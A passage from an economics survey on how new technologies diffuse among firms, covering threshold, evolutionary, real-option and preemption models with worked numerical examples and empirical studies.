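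Another difficulty is that the size of a farm may depend on the machine. A writer in the U.S. government's agricultural report for 1862 observed that farmers with reapers could sow more because they no longer feared a shortage of workers at harvest. Pomfret accepted that this effect would undermine his ranking of causes, but he thought the model could still account for the total number of reapers. Olmstead and Rhode found the same problem with a later machine in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*. Larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors, and tractors in turn made farms larger.

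### Two curves for British industry

Stephen Davies extended the approach to manufacturing in *The Diffusion of Process Innovations* (1979), which covered 22 innovations in British industry after the Second World War. In his model, a firm adopts when it expects the equipment to pay for itself within the longest payback time it will accept. The expected and acceptable times both vary with the firm's size and with other factors, so a large firm is likely, but not certain, to adopt early.

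Davies took the logarithm of firm size to be normally distributed. Leaving aside the differences between firms of equal size, this gives

D(t) = Φ((M − ln z*(t))/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and M and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log size. The shape of the diffusion curve then depends on how the break-even size falls over time.

Davies expected the makers of cheap, technically simple equipment to find most of the improvements early. He therefore let ln z* fall in proportion to the logarithm of time, so that the equipment improves as much between the second and fourth years as between the fourth and eighth. The resulting curve is a cumulative lognormal, which rises quickly and then has a long tail. He expected expensive, complex plant to keep improving at a steadier rate. If ln z* falls by the same amount each year, the curve is a cumulative normal, which is symmetric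 and looks much like a logistic. For example, if both kinds of equipment reach 10 percent of firms in year 4 and 90 percent in year 16, the simple kind reaches half of firms in year 8 and the complex kind in year 10.

Early improvements to the equipment are therefore another possible reason why a curve is steepest before the halfway point. A two-year gap at the midpoint is also easy to miss in yearly data on a few dozen firms.

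### Large firms first

The most common finding in this literature is that large firms adopt before small ones, as Mansfield found for American industry. In the probit model, this is because a large firm can spread a fixed cost over more output. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, studied computer-controlled machine tools in 1,056 British engineering plants, of which 267 had adopted them by 1980. Larger plants had higher hazard rates. In the version of their model that lets the hazard rate rise over time, a plant with 1,000 workers was about one and a half times as likely to adopt in a given year as an otherwise similar plant with 100. This advantage is moderate given the tenfold difference in size, and the estimate is imprecise. Research staff and membership of a larger company had no significant effect.

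Size can also appear more important than it is. Rose and Joskow found that large American electric utilities adopted new generating technology earlier than small ones, but that conventional methods could overstate the effect of size by a factor of two. Large utilities build power stations more often, so they have more chances to choose the new technology, even if they are no more inclined to adopt it than small ones.

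The finding isn't strong evidence for the probit model in particular. Large firms also employ more engineers, see more salesmen and can better afford a failed experiment, so they might well adopt first under the epidemic model too. The probit model also doesn't require large firms to adopt first. David points out that firms that grew large because they suited the old technology won't necessarily gain most from the new one. For instance, a machine that replaces skilled workers may become profitable first in a small firm that has to pay high wages.

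### What sets the break-even point

If researchers can choose F and z*(t) freely, the model can reproduce any rising curve, so a good fit is little evidence for it. Testing the model requires estimating the break-even point from data other than the adoption record, as David did with wages and machine prices. The model by itself doesn't explain why those prices changed, or why manufacturers made cheaper and better machines. A firm that looks ahead and expects the price to drop may also wait even after adoption has begun to pay.

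If the model is right, public programs that only publicize a technology won't speed up its adoption. A farmer who grew too little grain for a reaper to pay for itself needed a cheaper machine or someone to share it with.

This conclusion depends on firms calculating correctly. David assumed full information to show that delay doesn't require ignorance, and did not claim that the assumption was realistic. It is doubtful for the reaper, since informed people disagreed by a factor of two about how long the machine would last. Random mistakes affect the model little. If some farmers overestimate their break-even point and others underestimate it, they behave as if farms varied more in size than they do, which lowers γ and stretches out the curve.

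Shared mistakes are more serious. If every farmer expects a reaper to last five years when it will last ten, those with between 35 and 62 acres will turn down a machine that would pay for itself. They may change their minds only when they see a neighbor's reaper still working in its seventh season. Their estimate of the break-even acreage then falls because they have learned from a user, and the delay depends as much on information as on farm size.

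## Evolutionary models, in which practices spread as firms grow, shrink and imitate

In evolutionary models, a technique can spread because more firms adopt it or because the firms that already use it outgrow those that don't. Epidemic and probit models include only adoption. Most evolutionary models derive from *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter.

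### Routines, and search when results disappoint

In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing and investing, without regularly checking whether better ones exist. A firm that earns an acceptable return mostly keeps its methods. If the return falls too low, the firm searches for better methods by experimenting with its own or looking at what other firms do. It may find nothing useful, or it may copy another firm's good method badly because much of the know-how lies in the habits of that firm's staff.

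In the probit model, a firm adopts a technology as soon as doing so is profitable. Nelson and Winter's firm may keep its old methods after that point because it is already making good money and isn't looking for alternatives. It may also know many users, which would make it likely to adopt in the epidemic model, and still have no reason to copy them.

Search of this kind can produce a slow start followed by a rush. Suppose a product sells for $100, the old method costs $85 a unit and the new one $75, and firms are content with a margin of $10 a unit. Firms using the old method make $15 a unit and don't search. Those using the new method make $25 and spend some of it on new capacity, which gradually pushes the price down. Once the price drops below $95, every firm still using the old method earns less than its $10 target, and they all start to search at about the same time. The hazard rate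 therefore rises as diffusion proceeds, because of falling profits rather than word of mouth. If a cartel or a regulator held the price at $100, these firms might never start to search.

Taken literally, the rule implies that the most profitable firms are the last to search, which fits poorly with the finding that large firms tend to adopt early. But searching can itself be a routine, as in a company whose engineering department has a yearly budget for trying new equipment, and large firms are more likely to have such departments.

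Giovanni Dosi, in a chapter of Nakicenovic and Grübler's *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior* (1991), defends the assumption that firms follow rules instead of calculating the best choice. A technique's future value depends on how many others adopt it, how much it improves as they do, and what they believe about it. Dosi argues that in such conditions it may be impossible even to define the rational choice. His argument is more convincing for a new kind of production system than for a reaper, whose costs a farmer could at least estimate.

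### Metcalfe's law

Suppose ten of an industry's 100 equally sized firms use a practice. If those ten grow and the other 90 shrink, the practice's share of output can rise from 10 to 50 percent while its share of firms stays at 10 percent. Mansfield counted firms from a fixed list, so his fitted curves reflect imitation but not growth. Measuring both imitation and growth requires the practice's share of output.

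Let x be the output of the firms that use the practice and y the output of the rest, so that the practice's share is s = x/(x + y). The odds, s/(1 − s), are then simply x/y. Taking logs,

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln x − ln y.

The rate of change of ln x is the growth rate of x, and likewise for y. The left side changes at the rate (ds/dt)/(s(1 − s)). Therefore

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(growth of users − growth of the rest).

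Metcalfe calls this the logistic law, to distinguish it from the logistic curve. The law follows from the definition of a share, so it holds for any practice in any industry and no data could refute it. A theory of diffusion therefore has to explain why the growth rates differ.

The law gives a logistic curve only if that difference is constant, and Metcalfe shows that constant growth rates guarantee this only when there are two practices. With three, the average growth rate of the other two rises as the faster one outgrows the slower. Suppose that practices A, B and C start with 90, 9 and 1 percent of output and that their output grows at 0, 5 and 10 percent a year. B's share of the industry rises for 45 years, to 32 percent. It then falls, although B's output is still growing at 5 percent a year, because C has become large enough to raise the industry's average growth above that rate. Someone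 who fitted a logistic curve to B's first 30 years would have forecast that B would take over the industry.

### How long growth alone takes

With two practices and a constant gap between their users' growth rates, that gap is the slope b of the logistic curve, so the 10–90 time is 4.4 divided by the gap. If users of the new practice grow 5 percentage points a year faster than other firms, their share of output takes about 48 years to rise from 1 to 10 percent and about 88 more to reach 90 percent. A gap of 20 points cuts the 10–90 time to about 22 years.

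A 20-point gap in annual growth between users and non-users is hard to sustain. In an industry whose total output is flat, users with a tenth of the market would have to grow by 18 percent a year while non-users shrank by 2 percent. Once users had nine tenths of the market, they would grow by only 2 percent a year, while non-users would lose 18 percent of their output annually. Non-users would presumably close or change their methods well before then.

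### Adding imitation

Now let some of the remaining firms switch. Write g for the growth gap that would exist without switching, and h for the hazard rate, here the fraction of the rest's output that changes over to the practice each year. Then

ds/dt = gs(1 − s) + h(1 − s).

If firms learn from users, as in the epidemic model, h is proportional to the practice's share, say h = ms. The two terms combine into

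ds/dt = (g + m)s(1 − s),

which is a logistic with slope g + m. With a growth gap of 5 points and an m of 0.15, the slope is 0.20 and the 10–90 time drops from 88 years to 22. That is quite slow copying: when half the industry's output uses the practice, only 7.5 percent of the rest switches each year. It still accounts for three quarters of the practice's gain in share. With an m of 0.40, the 10–90 time is just under 10 years, and growth contributes only a ninth of the gain.

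If the hazard rate is instead constant, because firms learn from outside sources or search at a steady rate, the equation is the Bass model with h in place of p and the growth gap g in place of q. A hazard rate of 5 percent a year and a growth gap of 5 points give a 10–90 time of about 27 years. So the Bass model's q, which marketers interpret as word of mouth, could also come from users growing faster than non-users.

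The two channels may reinforce each other if firms copy competitors that are doing well. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026) simulated a thousand firms, each watching about four others. When firms copied what most of their neighbors did, adoption stayed near 1 percent. When firms looked only at neighbors that outperformed them, adoption spread rapidly in nearly every run.

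The contrast depends a lot on the simulation's settings. A typical firm adopted once 70 percent of the neighbors it considered were users, so a firm that considered all four needed three of them to adopt first, while one that considered only more successful neighbors, and had just one, needed only that neighbor to adopt. The simulated technology also earned an average return of 150 percent per period, against 15 percent for traditional firms, so its users soon outperformed almost everyone around them. With a more ordinary advantage, it would more often be hard to tell which practice was better, because differences in returns would owe more to luck.

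### A technology can win while its pioneers lose

Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo (1988), in *Innovation, Diversity and Diffusion*, put growth, investment and learning into one simulated industry. Each firm's market share changes according to

dsᵢ/dt = A(Eᵢ − Ē)sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the firm's share, Eᵢ its competitiveness, which is higher when its prices are lower, and Ē the industry average. A measures how strongly the market rewards an advantage. According to Porcile Meirelles (2012), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a reprint of the article, A reflects the formal and informal rules of competition, such as limits on price wars. The equation fills in Metcalfe's law, because the growth gap between two groups of firms becomes A times the difference in their competitiveness.

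Firms choose between an established technology and a new one that is potentially better. A new machine's actual output is its potential multiplied by the firm's skill in using it. A firm's skill grows as it uses the new technology, and some of that skill becomes public. Firms that start later can draw on this public level of skill, which lags behind the average user's.

Firms invest by a payback rule, as in Davies's model. For the new technology, however, they accept a longer payback time. The extra time, called an "anticipation bonus", reflects how much they expect to gain from starting early. The bonus differs between firms, so they adopt at different times.

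A hypothetical example shows how a pioneer can lose. Suppose the old technology yields 100 units per worker and the new one could yield 200, but the first adopter starts with 40 percent of the skill needed. Its output falls to 80 units per worker, its costs rise and it loses market share. A few years later its skill has reached 70 percent, which gives 140 units. By then public skill stands at 60 percent, so a second firm that switches can go straight from 100 units to 120. The pioneer is still more productive, but it has shrunk and may not keep its lead long enough to recover.

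In the simulations Silverberg describes in his chapter of Nakicenovic and Grübler, the outcome depends on how fast firms learn. When private and public learning are both fast, the first adopters gain the most market share. At intermediate speeds, later adopters can do better, because the first adopters have borne too much of the cost of developing the technology. When learning is slow, the first adopters lose market share before they have learned to use the technology well, no other firms follow them, and diffusion reverses even though the technology is potentially superior.

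In the simulations, if private learning is fast enough for first adopters to come out ahead, faster leakage speeds up diffusion without taking away their advantage. Waiting is also risky, since a firm that is too cautious can lose so much of its market that it never catches up. Porcile Meirelles adds that if followers catch up quickly through imitation, the technology spreads mainly because they learn to use it, and if they don't, it spreads mainly because competition drives them out of the market.

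The simulated diffusion curves are close to logistic even though firms gain and lose market share as the technology spreads. A smooth curve is therefore little evidence of whether early adopters did well. The model also requires firms to have different expectations. If they all knew that learning speeds were intermediate, each would want another firm to go first. Some firms go first because they are more optimistic than others. When learning speeds are intermediate, their optimism is mistaken but benefits the rest of the industry.

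The simulations show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur. Silverberg finds it reassuring that the model can produce failed innovations, since many real innovations fail, but plenty of other models could produce them too.

### How strongly do markets favor productive firms?

Practices can spread through firm growth only if markets shift share towards better firms, and firms differ enough in productivity for this to matter. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, report that a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity typically produces more than three times as much per worker as one that is one standard deviation below.

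A study of about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007 split each industry's productivity growth into two parts. The "within" part comes from firms becoming more productive, and the "between" part from more productive firms gaining share. In the median industry, the between part was 10 percent of the total in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany, where jobs moved slightly towards less productive firms.

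This calculation uses shares of employment, which can mislead when a technique saves labor. A firm that installs a labor-saving machine might sell more while employing fewer people, and so appear to lose share. Dosi and colleagues therefore also looked at sales. In the median industry, productivity accounted for between 14 percent (Britain) and 19 percent (France) of the variance in firms' sales growth. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. A firm that became 10 percent more productive grew about 2 percentage points faster that year, but staying 10 percent ahead of its rivals added almost no further growth.

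Even the 2 points may be too high, because productivity here is value added per worker, and a year of strong demand raises both sales and value added before a firm hires more workers. Dosi and colleagues expect the remaining biases in their estimates to exaggerate the effect of productivity.

Giulio Bottazzi, Angelo Secchi and colleagues had found a still weaker relationship among French and Italian firms in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), with productivity accounting for only 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth. Part of the gap between the studies is due to method, because the 2010 study used only the current year's productivity and left out lasting differences between firms. It also found that efficient firms had persistently higher profits. Nelson and Winter's growth channel depends on firms turning such profits into new capacity, which many apparently don't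 do. This would help explain why a few dynamic firms can coexist with a larger group of much less progressive ones, as Dosi, Grazzi and Tomasi (2012) found in Italian manufacturing.

These studies say little about firms that open or close. Dosi and colleagues could not tell a closure from a gap in the data, and their American firms were all listed on the stock exchange. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used the U.S. manufacturing census, which covers individual plants. They calculated that between 1977 and 1987 about a quarter of the growth in output per unit of all inputs came from new plants replacing less productive ones that closed. This figure hardly depended on their method, but the figures for surviving plants did:

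| Source of growth, 1977–87 | Starting shares | Average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Plants becoming more productive | 48% | 65% |
| Share moving to more productive plants | −8% | 10% |
| Plants gaining both share and productivity | 34% | not separated |
| New plants replacing closed ones | 26% | 25% |

The first method weights each plant's improvement by its share of output in 1977 and counts separately the growth from plants that gained both productivity and share. The second uses the average of the 1977 and 1987 shares, which divides this growth between the first two rows. The 34 percent counted separately under the first method could mean that markets contributed a good deal by rewarding plants that improved. But some of it may be measurement error, because a plant that overstates its 1987 output by mistake appears to gain both productivity and share. Foster and colleagues consider the second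 method less vulnerable to such errors, but they find it less clear what it measures.

When they measured output per hour and used shares of hours worked, the 34 percent became −14 percent. Measurement error could explain this too, but in some industries the pattern was real. Steel plants, for example, became much more productive while shedding workers, and the average steelworker's plant went from 7,000 employees in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985.

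Selection through openings and closures is therefore stronger than selection among survivors, and Foster and colleagues found that its contribution grows with the length of the period studied. Not all of that contribution reflects competition between firms, because the data also record an exit and an entry when a company closes an old plant and builds a new one. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturing, as the same economists point out in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, so selection could be stronger or weaker in other sectors.

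### Consequences for adoption lags

If a practice made its users 20 percent more productive and nobody copied it, estimates by Dosi and colleagues imply that the users would grow about 3.6 percentage points faster in the year they improved and hardly any faster after that. A practice with 10 percent of the market would end up with 10.3 percent. Ordinary productivity differences therefore don't seem to produce even the steady 5-point gap in growth rates behind the 88-year figure.

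Plant turnover spreads a practice faster, but still slowly. In the American data, plants that closed between 1987 and 1992 had produced 13 percent of output in 1987. If old plants never changed their methods, every new plant used the practice, and the old plants' share of output fell by 13 percent every five years, the practice would take just under 80 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of output.

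Both calculations rely on average differences between firms, which have many causes. A practice that halved costs could give its users a much larger growth advantage than these studies usually observe, particularly if new firms could enter freely and raise money to expand. The estimates also come from periods when struggling firms could copy better ones, and copying narrows the measured growth gap.

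When a practice goes from 10 to 90 percent in a decade, imitation must usually account for most of the spread. Hybrid corn spread among Iowa's farmers along a logistic curve with a slope of 1.02 per year. Without imitation, farms with hybrids would have had to grow 102 percentage points a year faster than their neighbors. Long lags are more likely where a practice is hard to copy, because diffusion then depends on the slow growth of the firms that have mastered it. They are also more likely where competition is too weak to hurt firms with old methods, since those firms have little reason to look for better ones.

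## Choosing when to adopt, given rivals and uncertainty

Firms in the basic probit model buy a machine as soon as it is profitable, but they might do better by waiting. A firm that can choose when to buy has to weigh what it loses by waiting a year against the lower price or better information it may have by then. It also has to consider that a rival may buy first.

### A machine whose price is falling

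Suppose a machine saves a firm g dollars a year and lasts indefinitely. Its price at time t is k(t), and the interest rate is r. The value today of buying it at time t is

exp(−rt)(g/r − k(t)).

The best date is the one that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = rk − dk/dt.

The right side is what the firm saves by waiting a year, which is the interest on the purchase price plus the fall in the price. (A falling price makes dk/dt negative, so subtracting it adds to the total.) The firm should wait as long as this saving exceeds the benefit it forgoes.

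With 5 percent interest and a price falling 30 percent a year, it makes sense to buy only once the yearly benefit reaches 35 percent of the price. A $100,000 machine has to save $35,000 a year, and so pay for itself in under three years. If the price were steady, a saving of $5,000 a year would be enough. The price therefore has to fall by a factor of seven after the yearly saving first covers the interest, which takes ln(7)/0.3, or about six and a half years.

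If every firm in a probit model follows this rule, they all wait the same extra six and a half years, so the diffusion curve shifts later without changing its slope. But if the price stopped falling, the required saving would drop from 35 percent of the price to 5 percent, and every firm whose saving lies between those levels would want to buy at once. Adoption could therefore surge when a technology stops getting cheaper, although firms would take some time to believe that the price had stopped falling.

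Karshenas and Stoneman's data on computer-controlled machine tools in Britain support the rule. They used the price change that actually followed as a stand-in for the one plants expected. Their estimates imply that the average expected price drop cut a plant's hazard rate to about a third of what it would have been at a steady price. The effect is large, but the estimate rests on only about a dozen yearly price changes because all the plants faced the same prices.

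### Waiting for the next version

Buyers may also wait for a better machine. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued this in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He pointed out that a decision can look irrational to someone who assumes technology won't improve, yet make sense given what the buyer expected.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves $30,000 a year, and a new model will save $45,000 a year for the same price. When the new model comes out, the firm will want it even if it already owns the old one, because an extra $15,000 a year is worth $300,000 at 5 percent interest. If the old machine has no resale value, it has to earn back its cost before the new model comes out, which takes a little over three and a half years. The firm should wait if the new model is due sooner than that, and otherwise buy the old machine now and replace it when the new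 one comes out.

David concludes in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that government policies that speed up innovation among machine makers may delay adoption, because buyers expect the machines they buy now to become obsolete sooner.

Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey by Hoppe (2002), reports that Weiss studied manufacturers of printed circuit boards deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new way of attaching components. Uncertainty about further technological progress discouraged them from adopting the version then on sale.

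### Investments that a firm can't undo

A firm can gain by waiting even if it expects the machine to get neither cheaper nor better. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, and the firm can't get its $800 back.

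If the firm builds now, it expects revenue worth $1,100 and so a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $386 today, or $86 more. Waiting loses this year's $100 of revenue but saves $73 by delaying the $800 cost of building. It also lets the firm avoid spending $800 on a factory worth only $550 if the price falls, which adds $114. Without that $114, waiting would be worth $27 less than building now.

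The *option value of waiting* is what a firm gains by keeping an irreversible decision open while it learns more. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest if the project's value keeps changing unpredictably. Let V be the value of the completed project and I its cost. Three rates matter:

- r, the interest rate.
- σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V.
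- δ, the payout rate, which is the yearly income from the completed project as a fraction of V. The firm forgoes this income while it waits.

Pindyck shows that the option to invest is worth aV^β, where a is a constant and β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0,

or

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

The firm should invest when V reaches a threshold V*. At that point the option is worth exactly what investing would bring, so aV*^β = V* − I. The two must also respond equally to a small change in V, so βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V*/β = V* − I, and therefore

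V* = Iβ/(β − 1).

If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the terms in r − δ vanish and β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost before it is worth investing. The required ratio of value to cost is 1.4 at 10 percent volatility and 2.8 at 30 percent.

If the interest and payout rates are equal, V has no average trend for a firm that is indifferent to risk. A project worth exactly its cost today has an even chance of ever being worth twice that. So if many firms had such projects, and the projects' values moved independently, about half the firms would never see the value double and would never invest.

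The rule applies best to large, specialized investments such as a steel plant, whose only likely buyers are other steel companies suffering in the same slump. It is of little use for hybrid corn, because a farmer who regretted buying the seed could return to ordinary corn the next spring. The source of the uncertainty also matters. Azevedo and Paxson (2007) cite a result by Murto that uncertainty about technical progress doesn't delay investment on its own, but does when combined with uncertainty about revenue.

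*An Option-Value Approach to Technology in U.S. Manufacturing* tests the theory with data on the adoption of three advanced manufacturing technologies by individual American plants. Plants were more likely to adopt them in industries where investment was easier to reverse and where demand and technology were less uncertain. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because a given technology is more useful in some industries than in others.

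### Learning whether the innovation is any good

In Pindyck's example, the firm knows what the factory can do and is unsure only about prices. In Richard Jensen's 1982 model, which Hoppe describes, the firm doesn't know whether the innovation is good. It receives a stream of free reports that are right more often than not, and after each one it either adopts or waits for the next. Jensen proved that the best policy is to adopt once the firm's confidence that the innovation is good reaches a threshold.

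Suppose that 70 percent of reports are favorable if the innovation is good and 30 percent if it is bad. If the firm starts with confidence c, then after n reports, m of them favorable, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the innovation is good as

(c/(1 − c)) × (7/3)^m × (3/7)^(n−m).

Only the surplus of favorable over unfavorable reports matters. If the threshold is 80 percent, a firm that starts out 70 percent confident needs a surplus of one, a firm that starts at 50 percent needs two, and a firm that starts at 30 percent needs three. With one report a year on an innovation that really is good, reaching these surpluses takes an average of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 years. Otherwise identical firms can thus adopt years apart because their initial beliefs differ. If the innovation is bad, however, the most confident firm is also the most likely to adopt it, with a 43 percent chance of eventually doing so,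 against 8 percent for the least confident.

Every firm in this model eventually adopts a good innovation because the reports are free and keep coming. Kevin McCardle showed in 1985 that if firms must pay for information, a firm may stop buying reports after a run of unfavorable ones and permanently reject a good innovation.

Better-informed firms don't necessarily adopt sooner. Jensen later found that a firm able to gather and evaluate more information also sets a higher threshold for adopting, because it learns more by waiting. Consistent with this, the circuit board manufacturers in Weiss's study were less likely to adopt early if they had more skill and knowledge. The higher threshold may also help explain why Karshenas and Stoneman found that research staff had no significant effect on adoption.

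### Identical firms that adopt at different dates

The models so far assume that one firm's decision to adopt does not affect other firms' profits. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, showed that two identical competitors will adopt a new machine at different dates even when both know exactly what it is worth.

For example, suppose two rival firms each earn $100,000 a year with the old technology. If only one has the new machine, it earns $170,000 and its rival, which loses customers, earns $75,000. If both have it, each earns $110,000. The first adopter therefore gains $70,000 a year, and the second gains $35,000 as its earnings rise from $75,000 to $110,000.

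Suppose the price of the machine starts at $1 million and falls 30 percent a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Under the timing rule, each firm buys when its yearly gain reaches 35 percent of the price. One firm buys at $200,000, after 5.4 years, and the other at $100,000, after 7.7 years. If both bought on the same day, at least one would be buying too early or too late.

*Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* extends the argument to any number of firms and finds that they still adopt one after another, even if there are infinitely many. The result depends on each adoption lowering the gain to the next firm. That assumption is plausible for a machine that cuts costs and drives down the market price. But a technology such as a communications network becomes more valuable as others join, which can make each firm wait for the rest.

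In the example, the present value of the first adopter's profits, net of the machine's cost, is $100,000 higher than it would be if the machine didn't exist, while the follower's is only $26,000 higher. The follower in Reinganum's model accepts the smaller gain because each firm fixes its adoption date at the start and can't change it, which is hard to believe of firms that can watch each other.

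### The race to be first

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) lets firms react to each other. If one firm plans to buy after 5.4 years, its rival can buy slightly earlier and earn the leader's $100,000 instead of the follower's $26,000. The first firm then has a reason to buy earlier still. This is *preemption*, adopting earlier than one otherwise would to get ahead of a rival. It continues until the leader and follower earn the same.

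In the example, that happens after 2.0 years, when the machine costs $542,000. The follower still waits until year 7.7, because once its rival has the machine, its best date doesn't depend on when the rival bought it. The leader therefore earns $95,000 a year more than the follower for 5.6 years, which is worth $466,000 when discounted to the date of the first purchase. The price the follower pays later, discounted to the same date, is $76,000. The leader therefore pays $466,000 more, which exactly cancels its advantage.

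| Outcome | First adoption (year) | Second adoption (year) | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm fixes its date at the start | 5.4 | 7.7 | $100,000 | $26,000 |
| Race to be first | 2.0 | 7.7 | −$43,000 | −$43,000 |
| Both wait and buy together | 11.9 | 11.9 | $95,000 | $95,000 |

The race leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the machine. Each would do far better if both waited until year 11.9, when the price is below $29,000. But either firm could gain $100,000 instead of $95,000 by adopting first in year 5.4, so joint waiting is not an equilibrium. If a lone user earned $165,000 a year instead of $170,000, adopting first would bring only $92,000, and both joint waiting and the race would be possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Tirole prove that late joint adoption is an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. A 3 percent change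 in one profit figure could therefore move the first adoption from year 2 to year 12. This makes the theory hard to use for forecasting, since outsiders rarely know firms' profits that precisely.

When there are more than two firms, adopting first and adopting later need not be equally profitable. According to Hoppe, later researchers also found conditions that slow the race to adopt. For example, Michael Riordan showed that regulating prices and entry can delay adoption by reducing the incentive to adopt before a rival.

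### When no firm wants to go first

If everyone can see the first adopter's results, its rivals learn whether the machine works without paying to try it. Each firm may then prefer that another go first. Mariotti modeled this in 1992 as a waiting game, in which delay is costly but may let a firm learn from a rival's trial.

Suppose going first is worth $100,000 to a firm and following is worth $200,000. At 5 percent interest, a firm that waits a year loses $5,000 in interest but gains $100,000 if its rival adopts in the meantime. The expected gain equals the loss if the rival's hazard rate of adoption is 5 percent a year. With two such firms, the combined rate is 10 percent and the average wait for the first adoption is ten years. Adding more firms that could go first lengthens the wait. With five, the gain and loss balance for each firm when the other four have a combined rate of 5 percent.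 Each firm's rate is then 1.25 percent and the rate for all five is 6.25 percent, which makes the average wait 16 years.

In Mariotti's model, the first adoption reveals everything the other firms were waiting to learn, so they have no further reason to wait. Kapur (1995) assumed that each adoption reveals only part of this information. The remaining firms then play one waiting game after another, which spreads out their adoption dates.

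Hoppe combined the race to adopt first with the follower's chance to learn for free from the leader's experience, by assuming that the machine works only with some probability. If it fails, the leader loses its money and the follower never buys. In the two-firm example, leading is no longer the more profitable role once the chance of success falls below about 70 percent. Hoppe points out that a slightly less promising technology can therefore leave both firms better off, because it ends the race that would have consumed their profits.

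Golder and Tellis, whose work Hoppe reviews, studied 50 markets for new products and found that later entrants were more successful on average than pioneers, almost half of which failed. Earlier studies had made pioneering look better partly because they left out pioneers that had disappeared. The failure rate may not apply to firms adopting a technology, because buying a machine carries different risks from launching a product.

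### How much rivalry speeds up adoption

The option rule can account for rivalry. Suppose that each year a rival has probability h of taking the opportunity away for good. The last r in the equation for β then becomes r + h. With interest and payout rates of 4 percent, volatility of 20 percent and h at 20 percent, β rises from 2 to 4, and the project needs to be worth only 1.33 times its cost instead of twice. A substantial threat therefore removes most, but not all, of the reason to wait. This adjustment applies when a rival's move would eliminate the opportunity, as when a town has room for only one newspaper plant or cinema. If a firm can still adopt profitably after its rival, it loses much less when the rival moves first.

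*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* looks for such a threat among American drive-in theaters between 1945 and 1957. The owner of the first theater in a small town had little need to deter a second, and one in a large city had little hope of keeping others out, so preemption should matter most in mid-size markets. If owners cared only about the number of customers, early entry should become steadily more common as markets get larger. In the data, the relationship between early entry and market size is irregular, as preemption predicts. In the estimated model, preemption raises the number of early entrants in mid-size markets by as much as 50 percent but leaves the long-run number of theaters unchanged.

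Preemption mattered less among American hospitals buying magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, used differences between hospitals in adoption dates, local competition and demand to estimate the profits and costs in a timing game, then simulated adoption without each kind of rivalry. Competition changed adoption dates substantially, mostly through business stealing, in which one hospital's scanner takes patients from another. Preemption accounted for a significant but small share of the change.

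Such estimates must separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of other local differences. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* reports that hospitals acquired MRI more slowly between 1983 and 1993 where health maintenance organizations, insurers that try to hold down the cost of care, had a larger market share. If these insurers were also stronger in cities with many hospitals, researchers could mistake their influence for an effect of competition between hospitals.

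The evidence from manufacturing and publishing is mixed. David Genesove studied American daily newspapers' adoption of offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Hoppe reports his finding that when one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt. This is consistent with rivalry pushing newspapers to buy early, but a town that loses a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in a new press. Karshenas and Stoneman found little support for rival effects among the engineering plants they studied. Most of those plants probably sold to wider markets and had little hope of keeping competitors out.

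Even a strong race may have little effect on the middle of a diffusion curve. In the two-firm example, it brings the first adoption forward by more than three years but does not change the date of the second. Such a race mainly leads the first users to adopt sooner, while later users still buy when the price has fallen far enough for them.

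## How a technology improves while it spreads

Most of the models so far take the falling price of a machine as given, but the price may fall partly because earlier users bought the machine, and the machine itself changes too. When the Boeing 247 entered service in 1933, flying one seat one mile cost an airline 7.75 cents. By 1956 the figure for new twin-engine airliners was 2.20 cents, according to Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*. An airline that bought its first new twin-engine plane in 1956 therefore got a different machine from the one sold in 1933, and one that cost less to fly. Metcalfe says that what spreads is usually a "design opportunity" rather than a single innovation.

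Machines improve because their makers get better at building them, users get better at running them, and engineers adapt them for customers the first version didn't suit.

### The experience curve

After the Second World War, American researchers found that each doubling of the total number of airframes built had cut the labor needed per airframe by about 20 percent. The industry called this the "eighty percent curve". The general formula for an experience curve is

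C(n) = C(1)n^(−β),

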